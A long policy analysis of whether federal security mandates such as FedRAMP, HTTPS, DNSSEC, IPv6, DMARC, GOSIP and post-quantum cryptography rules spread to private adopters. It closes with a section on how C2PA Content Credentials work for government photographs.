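GSA announced a new process, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Under Rev5, a provider describes its controls mostly in prose. Under 20x, it reports on "Key Security Indicators", which are outcomes that software can measure repeatedly, such as whether every user signs in with a phishing-resistant method. The application rules in FedRAMP (2026) require a package showing the state of the service as the provider verified it within the previous seven days.

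Authorizations rose from 49 in fiscal 2024 (MeriTalk, 2025) to 114 in fiscal 2025 by July (GSA, 2025), while GSA was building the new process. According to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), GSA estimated that authorizations had taken about five weeks since the launch of 20x, down from more than a year.

Most of the improvement came from outside the 20x pilot, although GSA's wording suggests that 20x produced it. Of the 144 authorizations FedRAMP counted for the whole year, 131 went through the old Rev5 process and 13 through 20x. FedRAMP had assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog, and it had narrowed its final review to checking that agencies had enough information to judge the risk. The record total therefore includes many services that had already been waiting, and each got a lighter final check than it would have two years earlier.

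The 20x process has moved more slowly. A second pilot, for moderate services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its authorizations "certifications" and replaced the impact levels with four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D correspond roughly to low, moderate and high. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, was the first company to complete the full process at Class C. FedRAMP, which hopes to certify thousands of products, had by then also issued seven Class A certifications and about 26 pilot certifications in Classes B and C, and nearly 100 products were at the start of the process.

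FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory for all providers from 1 January 2027 and ends new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

### The separate government version

FedRAMP could improve the security of private customers if providers sold them the same service they had secured for agencies, but mostly they have not. FedRAMP admits that its requirements "effectively forced" providers to build government versions, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was government-focused.

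Suppose a company sells software for storing and searching contracts, and all its commercial customers, including a law firm, share one system. A federal agency wants the software, so the company copies it into a separate environment that only government customers can use. There, its engineers replace the encryption with a module that has passed the federal FIPS 140 tests. They also install a second set of scanning tools, limit who can log in and begin sending reports to the agency. The shared system gets none of these changes, and the law firm cannot move to the government environment.

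Other requirements affect the company's staff and its code. It has to train its engineers, record who approved each change and practise its response to a break-in. The same engineers look after the government and commercial systems and have little reason to follow two sets of procedures, so the law firm using the commercial system probably benefits. If the assessor finds a flaw in the application that lets one user open another's files, the company will fix it in the code that both systems share. But if the assessor finds a badly configured server in the government system, the law firm benefits only if somebody checks the commercial servers for the same mistake.

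Real providers describe much the same split. Four that GAO questioned had to duplicate capabilities such as vulnerability management in their commercial and federal environments, and two had to change their encryption. The data software company Precisely has been through FedRAMP twice. Its chief product officer, Matt Waxman, says in IT Brew's *What FedRAMP certifications could mean for private sector dealings* that private customers cannot use the government environment, but the company's internal practices and processes now cover every customer. Waxman has an interest in saying this because it makes the investment look better, but his claim is modest and fits what the controls require.

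The separate government version of a service can also be less secure than the commercial one. In 2023 a software trade association complained that FedRAMP took 4 to 12 months to review a significant change to a service. During that time, commercial customers could have a new security feature that agencies lacked.

M-24-15 directed FedRAMP to let providers make changes without advance approval, and the new rules are meant to do this. The advisory firm Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) predicts that a provider who handles the change well can run one secure commercial cloud for everybody instead of a frozen government copy. If that happens, private customers would receive the technical improvements as well as the organisational ones. It is too early to say whether it will. Google's pilot certification covers a government edition, Gemini for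 Government. Perplexity's covers its Enterprise and API platform, which businesses also buy, but the company says the service runs within a "certified environment", which may not be the one its other customers use.

### State governments and defence contractors

Outside the federal government, the evidence that FedRAMP's standards have spread is strongest where someone has made them binding. In 2021 the Texas legislature required the state's technology department to set up a certification programme for cloud services, TX-RAMP. State agencies must use certified services for most of their cloud contracts, and a provider can qualify by showing a FedRAMP authorization. Other states can use GovRAMP, a non-profit organisation called StateRAMP until 2025. It checks cloud services against controls from the same NIST catalogue that FedRAMP uses and has a quicker route for services FedRAMP has already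 authorized. No federal order required states to do this, and the design follows FedRAMP's so closely that the federal programme must be a large part of the cause.

This is an effect of the federal government going first, but it spreads the standard to other government buyers rather than private ones. It also improves commercial products less than it might, because a provider that already has a government version can sell that version to states too, as Microsoft does with its Government Community Cloud.

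A Defense Department contract clause requires private contractors that keep sensitive military information in an outside cloud to choose one with security equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level. In a December 2023 memorandum, the department said that an equivalent service must meet every control on the moderate list and have a FedRAMP-recognised assessor confirm it. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 2026* (2026), a consultancy's account of a public meeting, reports that FedRAMP refuses to take responsibility for "moderate equivalency".

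The clause has put companies on services that meet federal requirements and that they probably would not have paid for otherwise. But it covers only defence information, so a contractor can keep its payroll and marketing on an ordinary commercial service. Many contractors meet the requirement by buying a government version of a service, which leaves the commercial version unchanged.

### Private buyers, SOC 2 and ISO 27001

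No comparable rule tells a bank or a hospital chain to buy FedRAMP services. The claim that they value the authorization comes from people who sell to them. Waxman told IT Brew that being able to point to it is "extremely helpful" when a private customer reviews Precisely's security. Rob McCormick, chief executive of Avatara, which serves federal agencies, thinks it shows what a mature security practice looks like. Ryan Steelberg, who runs the AI company Veritone, does not think it will speed up a company's sales. He regards it as compliance and advises firms to find an agency that wants the product before paying for authorization.

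All three are sellers, but Steelberg's view counts for more because it runs against the usual sales pitch. Buyers' behaviour would be better evidence, such as private customers writing FedRAMP into their contracts or paying more for an authorized service. It would also help to know whether companies seek the certificate without any federal customer, but until recently they could hardly do so because they needed a sponsor or a place in the joint board's queue. Class A requires neither. If firms with no federal business apply for it in large numbers, private buyers probably care.

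For now, commercial customers usually ask cloud providers for something other than FedRAMP authorization. In the United States they most often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Only the security criteria are compulsory, and the provider designs its own controls to meet them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The customer can read the report, including the failures the accountants found.

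ISO 27001, an international standard, is more common in other countries. Certification covers how a company manages security. The company assesses its own risks, chooses controls and justifies leaving out any of the 93 on a standard list. An outside body audits the company every year and renews the certificate every three years.

Both schemes give the provider much more discretion than FedRAMP, which prescribes the controls and often the details, such as a 30-day limit for fixing high-risk weaknesses under Rev5. A FedRAMP authorization is therefore stronger evidence about the service it covers. But a SOC 2 report normally covers the commercial service that private customers buy, while a FedRAMP package for a government version describes a system they will never use. A sensible private buyer might therefore prefer the SOC 2 report, even though it is weaker evidence. SOC 2 also spread without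 any federal mandate, because customers kept asking for it.

The government has begun to accept security assessments that companies already use, much as agencies adopted the free HTTPS certificates already common on private sites. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP 20x Initiative Promises Major Changes for Federal Cloud Service Providers* (2025) reported that the first 20x pilot counted SOC 2 or the ISO 27000 standards as "a plus". However, no participant was interested in reusing such an assessment, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. Since August 2026, companies have been able to use a SOC 2 Type II report to apply for Class A, according to FedRAMP (2026).

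### What it costs, and who can afford it

Critics have long said that FedRAMP keeps small companies out, and figures from GAO support them. Eight providers, three of them small businesses, gave estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million for what they had spent on authorizations between 2020 and 2022. The estimates are hard to compare because one provider's figure of about $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million figure included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. Eight providers, again including three small businesses, told GAO that changing their services to meet the requirements was expensive and slow. Several had built their systems for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them.

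Four providers also had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted the services but did not want to review them, which is understandable given the cost. Most agencies' estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, and the Department of Veterans Affairs put its average at about $380,000. Later agencies can reuse the first agency's review and avoid much of that work, which gives each agency a reason to wait for another to go first. Developers and architects in California's green building market faced a similar deadlock.

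FedRAMP has responded by lowering the cost of entry. A company can apply for Class A without a sponsor, and once it has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher. The Department of Veterans Affairs has also clarified that a cloud company can win a contract before it is certified (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). OMB now requires agencies to report what authorizations cost them, and GAO has closed its three 2024 recommendations as implemented.

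These changes do more to address the sponsor problem than to reduce the engineering work. A small firm can now get listed, and even win business, before it spends heavily, but it has to start meeting a fuller set of requirements a year after it gets its first federal customer. Nobody has yet published what 20x costs a small provider at Class B or C.

### Who pays the assessor

Assessors are supposed to be independent, but the companies they assess choose and pay them, so a strict assessor may lose clients. The same is true of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and financial audits. FedRAMP adds checks by a sponsoring agency and its own office, which in principle catch what a lenient assessor lets through.

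The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that all three checks worked badly for GCC High, the version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. Microsoft hired two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms said privately that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence, which suggests that it did not expect them to put everything in reports their clients were paying for.

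Kratos says that it stands by its assessment, that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that its talks with FedRAMP were not a back channel. Coalfire declined to answer. Microsoft says it knew of no such conversations and had always responded to requests. GSA says that payment creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards, and that an assessor should record any problem as a formal finding. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation, and Kratos disputed the plan. The programme can therefore discipline assessors, but it did so here only because its own staff read the evidence closely.

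### Microsoft's government cloud

Under the sponsor route, agencies can use a service while FedRAMP is still reviewing it. The Justice Department authorized Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 after its own evaluation and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP began its review that April and asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. To simplify the task, reviewers asked Microsoft to start with just Exchange Online, its email system. According to ProPublica, they never got the detail they wanted even for Exchange Online, although Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail.

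By October 2023 FedRAMP's staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. The interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told the company it would have to start again. Microsoft objected, and at a meeting that December the Justice Department took its side.

FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, reopened the review in 2024 with a different team. The team finished reviewing two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the security of the whole. It still recommended authorization, because refusal would affect several agencies that already depended on the product. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a covering report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

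John Bergin, who dealt with FedRAMP for Microsoft, says no standard existed for the diagrams, so any diagram the company drew was bound to lack something. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where it could, never received the final team's criticisms and has since met the conditions. It also argues that the Justice Department and an accredited assessor had already evaluated the product, and that FedRAMP should have taken any complaint about the evaluation to the assessor. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said the programme has since strengthened its oversight, and that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to see that agencies have the information to decide.

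Bergin has a point about the diagrams, since an agreed format would have prevented much of the argument. But other large providers managed without one. And if FedRAMP only checks that agencies have enough information, its reviewers' finding that the information was insufficient should have counted against the authorization. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote M-24-15, objects that the public expects more than paperwork from the programme. The memorandum required FedRAMP to analyse and validate providers' security claims.

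Coalfire welcomes the lighter review in *RAMPcon 2025 Redefining FedRAMP for the Future* (2025), arguing that the office's comments usually concerned documents rather than how a provider had implemented its controls. That may well be right for most services, but the documents missing for GCC High were about encryption, and without them reviewers could not tell whether the control worked. The programme now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million a year, its lowest in a decade by ProPublica's account, so it would struggle to conduct many reviews as deep as the GCC High review.

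Microsoft marketed GCC High to Boeing and other defence contractors as meeting the Pentagon's requirement, though FedRAMP had not authorized it. As the review dragged on, some contractors worried that they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask what was happening. As the requirement spread, it became harder for FedRAMP to reject a product that contractors were using to meet it.

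FedRAMP could avoid this by forbidding agencies to use a service until its review is over. When reviews took a year or two, such a ban would have kept new products from agencies for that long, but with reviews of about five weeks the delay would be much shorter. The 20x pilot has instead repeated the pattern in a milder form. Some products earned limited pilot certifications before FedRAMP released the permanent rules, and by November 2026 these had seen "wide-scale usage across government", according to a FedRAMP statement that Will quotes. The programme said it lacked the data to show how widely they were used. Its public marketplace stopped displaying the number of agencies reusing each authorization in July 2026.

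## What separates the cases, tested on three other federal mandates

Private organisations adopted HTTPS almost completely, IPv6 about halfway and DNSSEC hardly at all, and few private buyers seem to care about FedRAMP. Agencies' own compliance does not explain this ranking, since they complied better with the DNSSEC mandate than with the IPv6 one.

| | HTTPS | DNSSEC | IPv6 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
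| Date of mandate | June 2015, second order October 2017 | August 2008 | August 2005, further orders 2010 and 2020 | December 2011 |
| Private trend before it | Rising steadily | Almost no use | Almost no use | None, since the scheme was new |
| Compliance | Missed the 2016 deadline, but about 75% of parent domains had HTTPS by January 2017 | 82% of domains signed by October 2014, nearly five years late | Met a very narrow goal in 2008, then missed later targets by a wide margin | 1,478 authorizations at 24 agencies by April 2023, though nine agencies also used unauthorized services |
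| Product support | Universal before the mandate | Good in DNS software, uneven among registrars and cloud providers | Wide, but often incomplete | Mostly separate government versions |
| Private use | 95–99% of Chrome page loads by about 2020 | 4.3% of .com domains in 2023 | About 50% in the United States in October 2025 | Little evidence that private buyers ask for it |
| Spillover | Very little (high confidence) | Some in software (moderate confidence), almost none in signing (high confidence) | Perhaps some in products (low confidence), little in use (moderate confidence) | Clear among states and defence contractors (high confidence), small among other customers (moderate confidence) |

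The last row is a judgement about what would have happened without each order. No study has measured it directly for any of the four.

### Conditions that seem to matter

A major difference between the cases is whether an adopter benefits before others act. HTTPS protected a site's visitors from the day its owner turned it on, and IPv6 saved mobile carriers money from the start. Owners who signed their domains, and offices that added IPv6, gained little until others acted too.

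Huston, in *Is Infrastructure Security an Internet Market Failure?*, applies the same reasoning to network security in general. Programs cannot count on every network being secure, so they protect themselves, and Huston puts the extra value of a partly secured network at zero. Companies that run networks or DNS servers therefore cannot charge customers more for adding security and have little reason to pay for it.

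The standard also has to be cheap and automatic to turn on, preferably by an organisation that can do it for many others at once, as hosting companies did for HTTPS. A gatekeeper can then reward adoption or penalise inaction. Browser makers did both for HTTPS, and registries in the Netherlands, Sweden and the Czech Republic gave discounts for DNSSEC signing.

All of this can spread a standard without government action. Government adoption usually causes the spread only when the government is a big enough customer to shape the product and suppliers sell that same product to everyone else. FedRAMP met the first condition but mostly not the second, because providers built a separate version for agencies.

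Public measurement and a lasting mandate affect whether agencies comply more than whether industry follows. Agencies signed their domains faster once the Department of Homeland Security began sending weekly scan results, and if OMB had dropped the order at the 2009 deadline, most federal domains would probably have stayed unsigned. But agencies fell far short on IPv6, even though NIST published their progress and the orders have lasted 20 years. Measurement seems to work when agencies can finish the job without much risk to their services.

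### The arithmetic of market share

In September 2010 a security company tested 1,185 federal domains for DNSSEC. APNIC puts the number of .com names at 159.4 million. Signing all 1,185 federal domains would have raised the signed share of .com by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, even if each had counted as a .com name.

Raising that share by one percentage point would take about 1.6 million newly signed names, more than 1,300 times the federal total. A registrar that signed 100,000 names would add 84 times as many as the whole federal government could. The two counts were taken about 15 years apart, and .com was smaller in 2010, but even with half as many .com names there would be only one federal domain for every 67,000.

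The federal share of visits was also small. Visits are a fairer measure than domain names because far more people visit the IRS website than a typical .com site.

Government is far more important as a customer than as a holder of domain names. The upper estimate that Nagle cites for governments' share of software firms' revenue is 27 percent, and even a tenth of that would be more than 3,000 times the federal share of domain names. A purchasing rule therefore uses much more of the government's market power than an order about federal websites or domain names. The revenue share varies widely by product, and agencies may be major customers for encryption hardware but minor ones for web hosting.

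These conditions come from the four cases they explain, so they were bound to fit. Three other federal mandates offer a check, though a weaker one than a real forecast, because anyone applying the conditions today already knows roughly how those mandates turned out.

### Forged email and DMARC

Email's designers in the 1980s built in very little security, so anyone can send a message that appears to come from irs.gov. To help prevent this, a domain's owner can now publish a list of the servers that may send its mail (SPF) and have them sign each message (DKIM). DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, ties SPF and DKIM to the address the recipient sees. The owner publishes a policy for mail that fails: "none" (deliver it anyway), "quarantine" (treat it as spam) or "reject". A policy of "none" stops no forgeries, but the owner can use it to collect reports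 on who sends mail in its name.

The 2017 Homeland Security order on federal websites also gave agencies one year to set the DMARC policy on all their domains to "reject", as CISA records. The conditions predict that agencies would mostly comply, because the deadline was close and anybody can look up a domain's policy. They also predict little effect on private use, even though a lone adopter protects its own name wherever the recipient's mailbox provider checks. Setting "reject" takes work, because an owner that overlooks a legitimate mailing service will lose that service's mail. Federal agencies had little more than a thousand domains, and no gatekeeper required DMARC until Google and Yahoo did in 2024. Private adoption should therefore have followed its earlier trend after 2017 and jumped in 2024.

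Agencies mostly complied. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reports that DMARC use on federal domains rose from about 18 percent to 85 percent in the year after the order, with 74 percent at "reject". Valimail's *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow* (2018) gives only 57 percent, from a longer list of domains. Some of the shortfall was in defence and intelligence bodies, where the department's directives have limited reach. None of their 65 domains in Fortra's count had reached "reject", compared with 79 percent of the others. Later figures in Valimail's *DMARC records saw 70% growth in the past year* imply that about 73 percent of federal domains were enforcing a policy.

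Private use grew as quickly before the order as after it. *Number of Domains Actively Using DMARC Triples* (2017), from the industry group DMARC.org, counted 62,066 domains with valid records in the autumn of 2016 and 193,958 a year later, about two weeks before the order. *DMARC Policies Up 250% in 2018* (2019) gives 240,151 for the end of 2017 and about 630,000 for the end of 2018, and *DMARC Policies Increase 300% Over 2019* (2020) gives 1.89 million a year after that. Use tripled in the year before the order, grew 2.6-fold in 2018 and tripled again in 2019. These counts cover only part of the internet, but nothing in them suggests the order changed the pace.

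The change came in 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to their users (Länge, Ballreich et al., *From Matrix to Metrics*, 2026). Microsoft followed in May 2025. Just before the 2024 rules began, about 1.23 million of the ten million most popular domains had DMARC records, according to Spam Resource's *DMARC adoption trends* (2024). By the end of February 2024, the rules had led more than half a million other domains to add one, according to Valimail's *DMARC growth in 2024* (2024). Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance*, which tracks nearly 73 million domains, found that adoption from February to December 2024 was more than twice as fast as in the same period of 2023.

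The conditions predicted the timing correctly, but they don't predict how far adopters would go. Google and Yahoo accept a policy of "none", and many domain owners stopped there. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reports DMARC records on 458,467 of the million most popular domains in July 2026. Fewer than half of those domains, about 22 percent of the million, enforced a policy on all mail. The most common record, which 58,064 domains shared word for word, sets the policy to "none" and does not request reports.

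The federal order required more, and adoption went further as a result, at least among the agencies it bound. Some companies reached enforcement without any order. EasyDMARC (2026) reports that over 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies enforce a policy. This is probably because criminals have more to gain from forging a famous company's mail. A gatekeeper's rule spreads what the gatekeeper checks for, and domain owners do more only if they benefit themselves.

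### GOSIP

The Government OSI Profile (GOSIP) was the federal version of OSI, the family of network protocols that lost to TCP/IP. According to *GOSIP Overview*, the government adopted it as a federal standard in February 1989 and began enforcing it in August 1990. From then on, agencies had to specify it whenever they bought new networking products or services or made major upgrades.

The conditions predict that the OSI mandate would fail. An organisation that ran only OSI could communicate only with others that had it. Staff would have to learn an unfamiliar system, and no gatekeeper could make private networks adopt it. The government was a large customer, but a supplier could satisfy it by adding OSI to products that also ran TCP/IP. Agencies would therefore be expected to buy OSI to satisfy the rule but keep using what they had, and companies would be expected to ignore it.

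That is roughly what participants remember. Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, quotes a history in which many network administrators kept running TCP/IP, reasoning that the rule covered purchases but not use. The IPv6 purchasing rule later had the same gap. Andy (2022), in the same online discussion, recalls a GOSIP plan and is sure it "just went on a shelf" once the agency had met the requirement to write one. *GOSIP*, a trade report from the period, noted that TCP/IP had a massive installed base, especially in the federal government, and that experts expected it to stay popular because it was available and proven.

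*Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990), published in the month that enforcement began, set out what the policy meant for the internet. Cerf (2022), who had co-designed TCP/IP, recalled that the document's purpose was to let people use TCP/IP indefinitely while OSI products matured. He also recalled that in 1992, as president of the Internet Society, he asked NIST for a new panel to compare the two. These recollections come 30 years later from people who mostly preferred TCP/IP, but the outcome is not in dispute.

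GOSIP is an easy test because nearly everything worked against it, so we cannot use it to determine which condition mattered most. It does suggest making one condition stricter, so that a lone adopter must gain something the technology already in place does not provide. OSI might have attracted an organisation with no network, but most buyers already had TCP/IP or could get it. Similarly, HTTPS reduces what a lone adopter gains from DNSSEC, and address sharing reduces what one gains from IPv6.

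TCP/IP, the winner, was also a government project. The Defense Department paid for its development and moved its own research network to it in 1983. In that case, federal first adoption did help to spread a networking standard, even without a large share of any market, because universities and contractors wanted to join the department's network and needed TCP/IP to do so. Few federal systems since then have been as attractive to outsiders, and agencies have usually made exceptions for partners who could not upgrade.

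### Post-quantum encryption

Most secure connections depend on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which two computers use to agree on a secret key and to prove their identities. A large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it if one is built. NIST ran an open competition from 2016 to 2024 to choose replacements, including a key-agreement method called ML-KEM.

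The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires agencies' most sensitive systems outside national security to use post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures, which prove identity, by the end of 2031. According to The Hacker News (2026), the previous government-wide target was 2035.

Based on these conditions, post-quantum key agreement should spread across the web well before the federal deadline. Both ends of a connection must support it, but a few browser makers and content networks can turn it on for most people with a software update, without any action by visitors or site owners. Post-quantum signatures should spread later because they add no protection until somebody has a suitable quantum computer, they are larger than the old ones, and browsers, certificate authorities and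 servers all have to change.

Since 2022, Cloudflare has offered post-quantum key agreement on all the websites it serves, and from then on its use depended on browsers (*Quantum Security & PQC*). InfoQ (2025) reports that the share of human traffic to Cloudflare with post-quantum encryption rose from 29 percent at the start of 2025 to about half by the end of the year. Goldberg and Voci (2026), in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, put the share at over two-thirds of browser traffic around the time of the order, four and a half years before the first federal deadline. They say the move to post-quantum signatures has only just begun.

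TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which includes bots, shows a rise from 32 to 57 percent of requests in a year. Over the same year, IPv6 fell from 31 percent to just under 30. All these figures are for Cloudflare's network, where every site has the feature automatically, so the share on the rest of the web is probably lower.

The prediction holds so far, but the government may deserve more credit here than it does for HTTPS. Goldberg and Voci, who write for Cloudflare, say that deployment on the web went quickly because engineers agreed on one method, which combines ML-KEM with an older technique. IPsec, a protocol for linking private networks, had no such agreement, and suppliers shipped incompatible versions that delayed the change by years. NIST's competition made agreement easier, but that help came from the government as a writer of standards and would have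 been available even if no agency had a deadline.

Federal deadlines may have mattered too. The 2035 target and the 2030 to 2033 deadlines for national security systems all date from 2022, before most of the growth, so suppliers may have acted early because they expected agencies to demand post-quantum security. This explanation is less likely for Cloudflare, which says it has worked on post-quantum security since 2019, but it could still apply to other companies.

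Federal purchasing has its best chance of spreading post-quantum cryptography in products that browser makers and content networks do not control. CISA lists web browsers and cloud platforms among the product types in which post-quantum support is already common, and routers, firewalls, email servers, databases and the hardware that stores encryption keys among those in which it is not. The executive order gives regulators until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule that would require certain contractors to meet NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Goldberg and Voci expect the contractor requirements to matter more than the rest of the order, because hospitals, banks and small businesses will end up with the same products.

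That depends on suppliers selling one version to everybody. Agencies need cryptographic modules that have passed federal validation, which has been slow. Slow approval of changes was one reason government cloud services fell behind commercial ones. The order directs NIST to speed up validation. It does not define "transition," and Goldberg and Voci point out that a system could support the new method while still accepting the old one, which would let an attacker force a connection back to the old one. The 2005 IPv6 order also left a term undefined, which let agencies comply with very little work.

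### Where the conditions fall short

The Dutch, Swedish and Czech discounts worked because they went to registrars, even though a domain owner acting alone gained almost nothing. The benefit only has to reach whoever decides, even if that is not the owner or the user. India's carriers similarly turned on IPv6 for hundreds of millions of customers who had no reason to care.

Gatekeepers' actions could be a result of adoption as well as a cause of it. Browser makers held back their warnings about HTTP until most traffic was encrypted, so part of the warnings' apparent effect may be a trend that was already under way. DMARC is better evidence that gatekeepers cause adoption, because Google and Yahoo acted when only about one in eight of the ten million most popular domains had a record, and adoption jumped within weeks.

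Huston offers a rival explanation for much of the pattern. Over the past 20 years, value on the internet has moved from shared infrastructure to applications and the companies that run them, and applications now provide their own security. On this view, DNSSEC stalled because it protects a layer that nobody earns much from, and HTTPS spread because it belongs to the application. Huston concludes that regulation, the usual remedy for a market failure, would do harm here by imposing costs on infrastructure companies that have little money. This explanation and the one about lone adopters lead to the same prediction in most of these cases. They differ over the Netherlands, where the evidence favours incentives because a small payment was enough to get infrastructure secured.

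Goldberg and Voci take nearly the opposite view from Huston. They say federal leadership and purchasing have a long record of spreading technology, and cite IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI (a system of signed records of which network may announce which block of internet addresses). They offer no evidence, and the present state of the three standards gives their claim limited support. Huston found that 54 percent of advertised IPv4 routes had no RPKI record, and that about 90 percent of the million most popular domain names had no DNSSEC signature.

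Still, they could be right even if the usual figures don't show it. A purchasing rule may lead a router maker to add a feature, pay for testing and train engineers, and customers worldwide may benefit years later. Comparing private use just before and just after a mandate would miss an effect that builds up over a decade, and comparing countries would miss it because they buy the same routers. IPv6 fits this account reasonably well. Commercial use surged between 2015 and 2020, at least five years after the purchasing rule took effect, and carriers could not have turned IPv6 on if their equipment had not supported it.

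The same argument does not work for HTTPS, which had product support long before OMB's order, or for DNSSEC signing, which few .com owners took up even after software and services for it were on sale. Better products and more trained staff can help, but the remaining obstacles in those two cases were cost and the lack of any reason to act. Any undercount of the effect of federal mandates is most likely for IPv6 and for network equipment generally.

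The post-quantum purchasing rule is a good opportunity to find out, by comparing suppliers that sell to agencies with those that do not. CISA's list already identifies the kinds of product in which support is still uncommon. Researchers could record now which suppliers of those products have federal customers, then check in 2030 whether those suppliers added support sooner than the others and whether they added it for all their customers.

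## Content provenance and federal use of Content Credentials

Content Credentials are a newer standard, and nobody yet knows how far they will spread. They are signed records attached to a photograph, video, sound recording or document that list its origin, edits and any use of AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021, writes the specification, which anyone can use for free. Some American agencies already sign their own photographs, although no government-wide order requires it.

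### From the camera to the phone screen

If an Army photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the camera calculates a hash as it saves the file. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered a single pixel. The camera records the hash in a manifest, along with details such as the camera model and the time. It then signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that connects the key to the camera's maker.

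Anyone with checking software can later recalculate the hash and verify the signature. The software also checks whether the signer is on the C2PA Trust List, which works much like a browser's list of certificate authorities. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a "valid" credential, where nobody has tampered with the file or its record, from a "trusted" one, where the signer is also on the list. The distinction matters because, according to the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), an early version of the specification treated certificates people had issued to themselves as trusted.

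Next, a public affairs officer crops the photograph. The crop changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. If the officer uses a program that supports the standard, such as Photoshop, the program writes a second manifest that lists the edits, includes the camera's manifest as history, and carries a new hash and signature. A program without support may drop the camera's manifest or leave it attached to the cropped picture. If the manifest is still attached, checking software reports that somebody altered the picture, but it cannot distinguish a harmless crop from a malicious change.

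These signatures identify tools rather than people. An organisation that wants to vouch for a picture adds a separate identity statement and signs it with a second certificate (IPTC, 2026). Software can check these certificates against a list of verified news publishers kept by IPTC, a standards body for the news media.

The Army's website probably makes smaller copies of the photograph for phones. Resizing changes the pixels, so each copy needs its own signature. The systems that store and deliver the site's pictures may also strip the provenance record unless somebody changes their settings.

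Finally, a reader posts the photograph on a social network. Many platforms discard attached data when they process an upload. LinkedIn reads the record before discarding it and puts a small "cr" pin on the picture, which viewers can click to see the tool and the signer. But the copy that LinkedIn displays no longer contains the record, so viewers have to trust what LinkedIn tells them. On a network without a pin, or after somebody takes a screenshot, viewers see no sign that the photograph ever had a record.

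### What a credential proves

A trusted credential is good evidence that a particular tool signed this exact picture and that nobody has changed it since, but the picture can still be misleading. The people in it may have posed, or the caption may name the wrong town. The credential contains the signer's own claims. Software that reads it does not test the picture for signs of AI, so the software gives no warning about a fake that has no credential.

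A missing credential is weak evidence that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures don't have one. If 1 in 100 genuine photographs had a credential and no fakes did, 99 in 100 genuine photographs and all fakes would lack one, so a missing credential would hardly change the odds that a photograph is fake. If instead 95 in 100 genuine photographs had one, a missing credential would multiply those odds by 20.

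The main guidance documents disagree on how to treat content without credentials. The NSA says that a lack of provenance information should not automatically make a picture less trustworthy, since people may withhold it for privacy or lack the equipment. C2PA advises readers to treat such content "cautiously". IPTC hopes that missing credentials will one day be enough of a signal. For now the NSA is right, and C2PA's advice will become reasonable only if signing becomes routine. Browser makers likewise held back their HTTP warnings until most traffic was encrypted.

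### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is one of two techniques that can reconnect a picture with a lost provenance record, or manifest. It is a faint pattern in the pixels that software can read but people cannot see. It can hold little more than an identifying number, so the signer keeps a copy of the manifest in an online database, and the software uses the number to find it. Watermarks can survive cropping, colour changes and screenshots.

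A fingerprint is a number that the signer calculates from the picture's appearance and stores with the manifest, without changing the picture. Later, software calculates the number for a copy stripped of its manifest and searches for a close match, much as a phone app identifies a song from a few seconds of sound. Engineers call the combination of signed record, watermark and fingerprint "durable" Content Credentials.

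Both techniques are statistical and sometimes miss a match or find a false one. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original so that a person can compare the two. An attacker can also remove or fake a watermark. This is easier if the method is public, so companies keep their methods secret, and checking software has to query each company's service in turn. Adobe published a method called TrustMark, but IPTC regards it as protection against accidental loss only. Engineers have proposed using TrustMark to tell checking software which company's secret watermark to look for.

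Recovering a record also depends on somebody paying to keep the database running. HTTPS does not have this weakness, because a browser gets everything it needs from the site during the visit. An agency that wants people to be able to check its photographs in 20 years has to maintain the database for that long or trust a supplier to do it.
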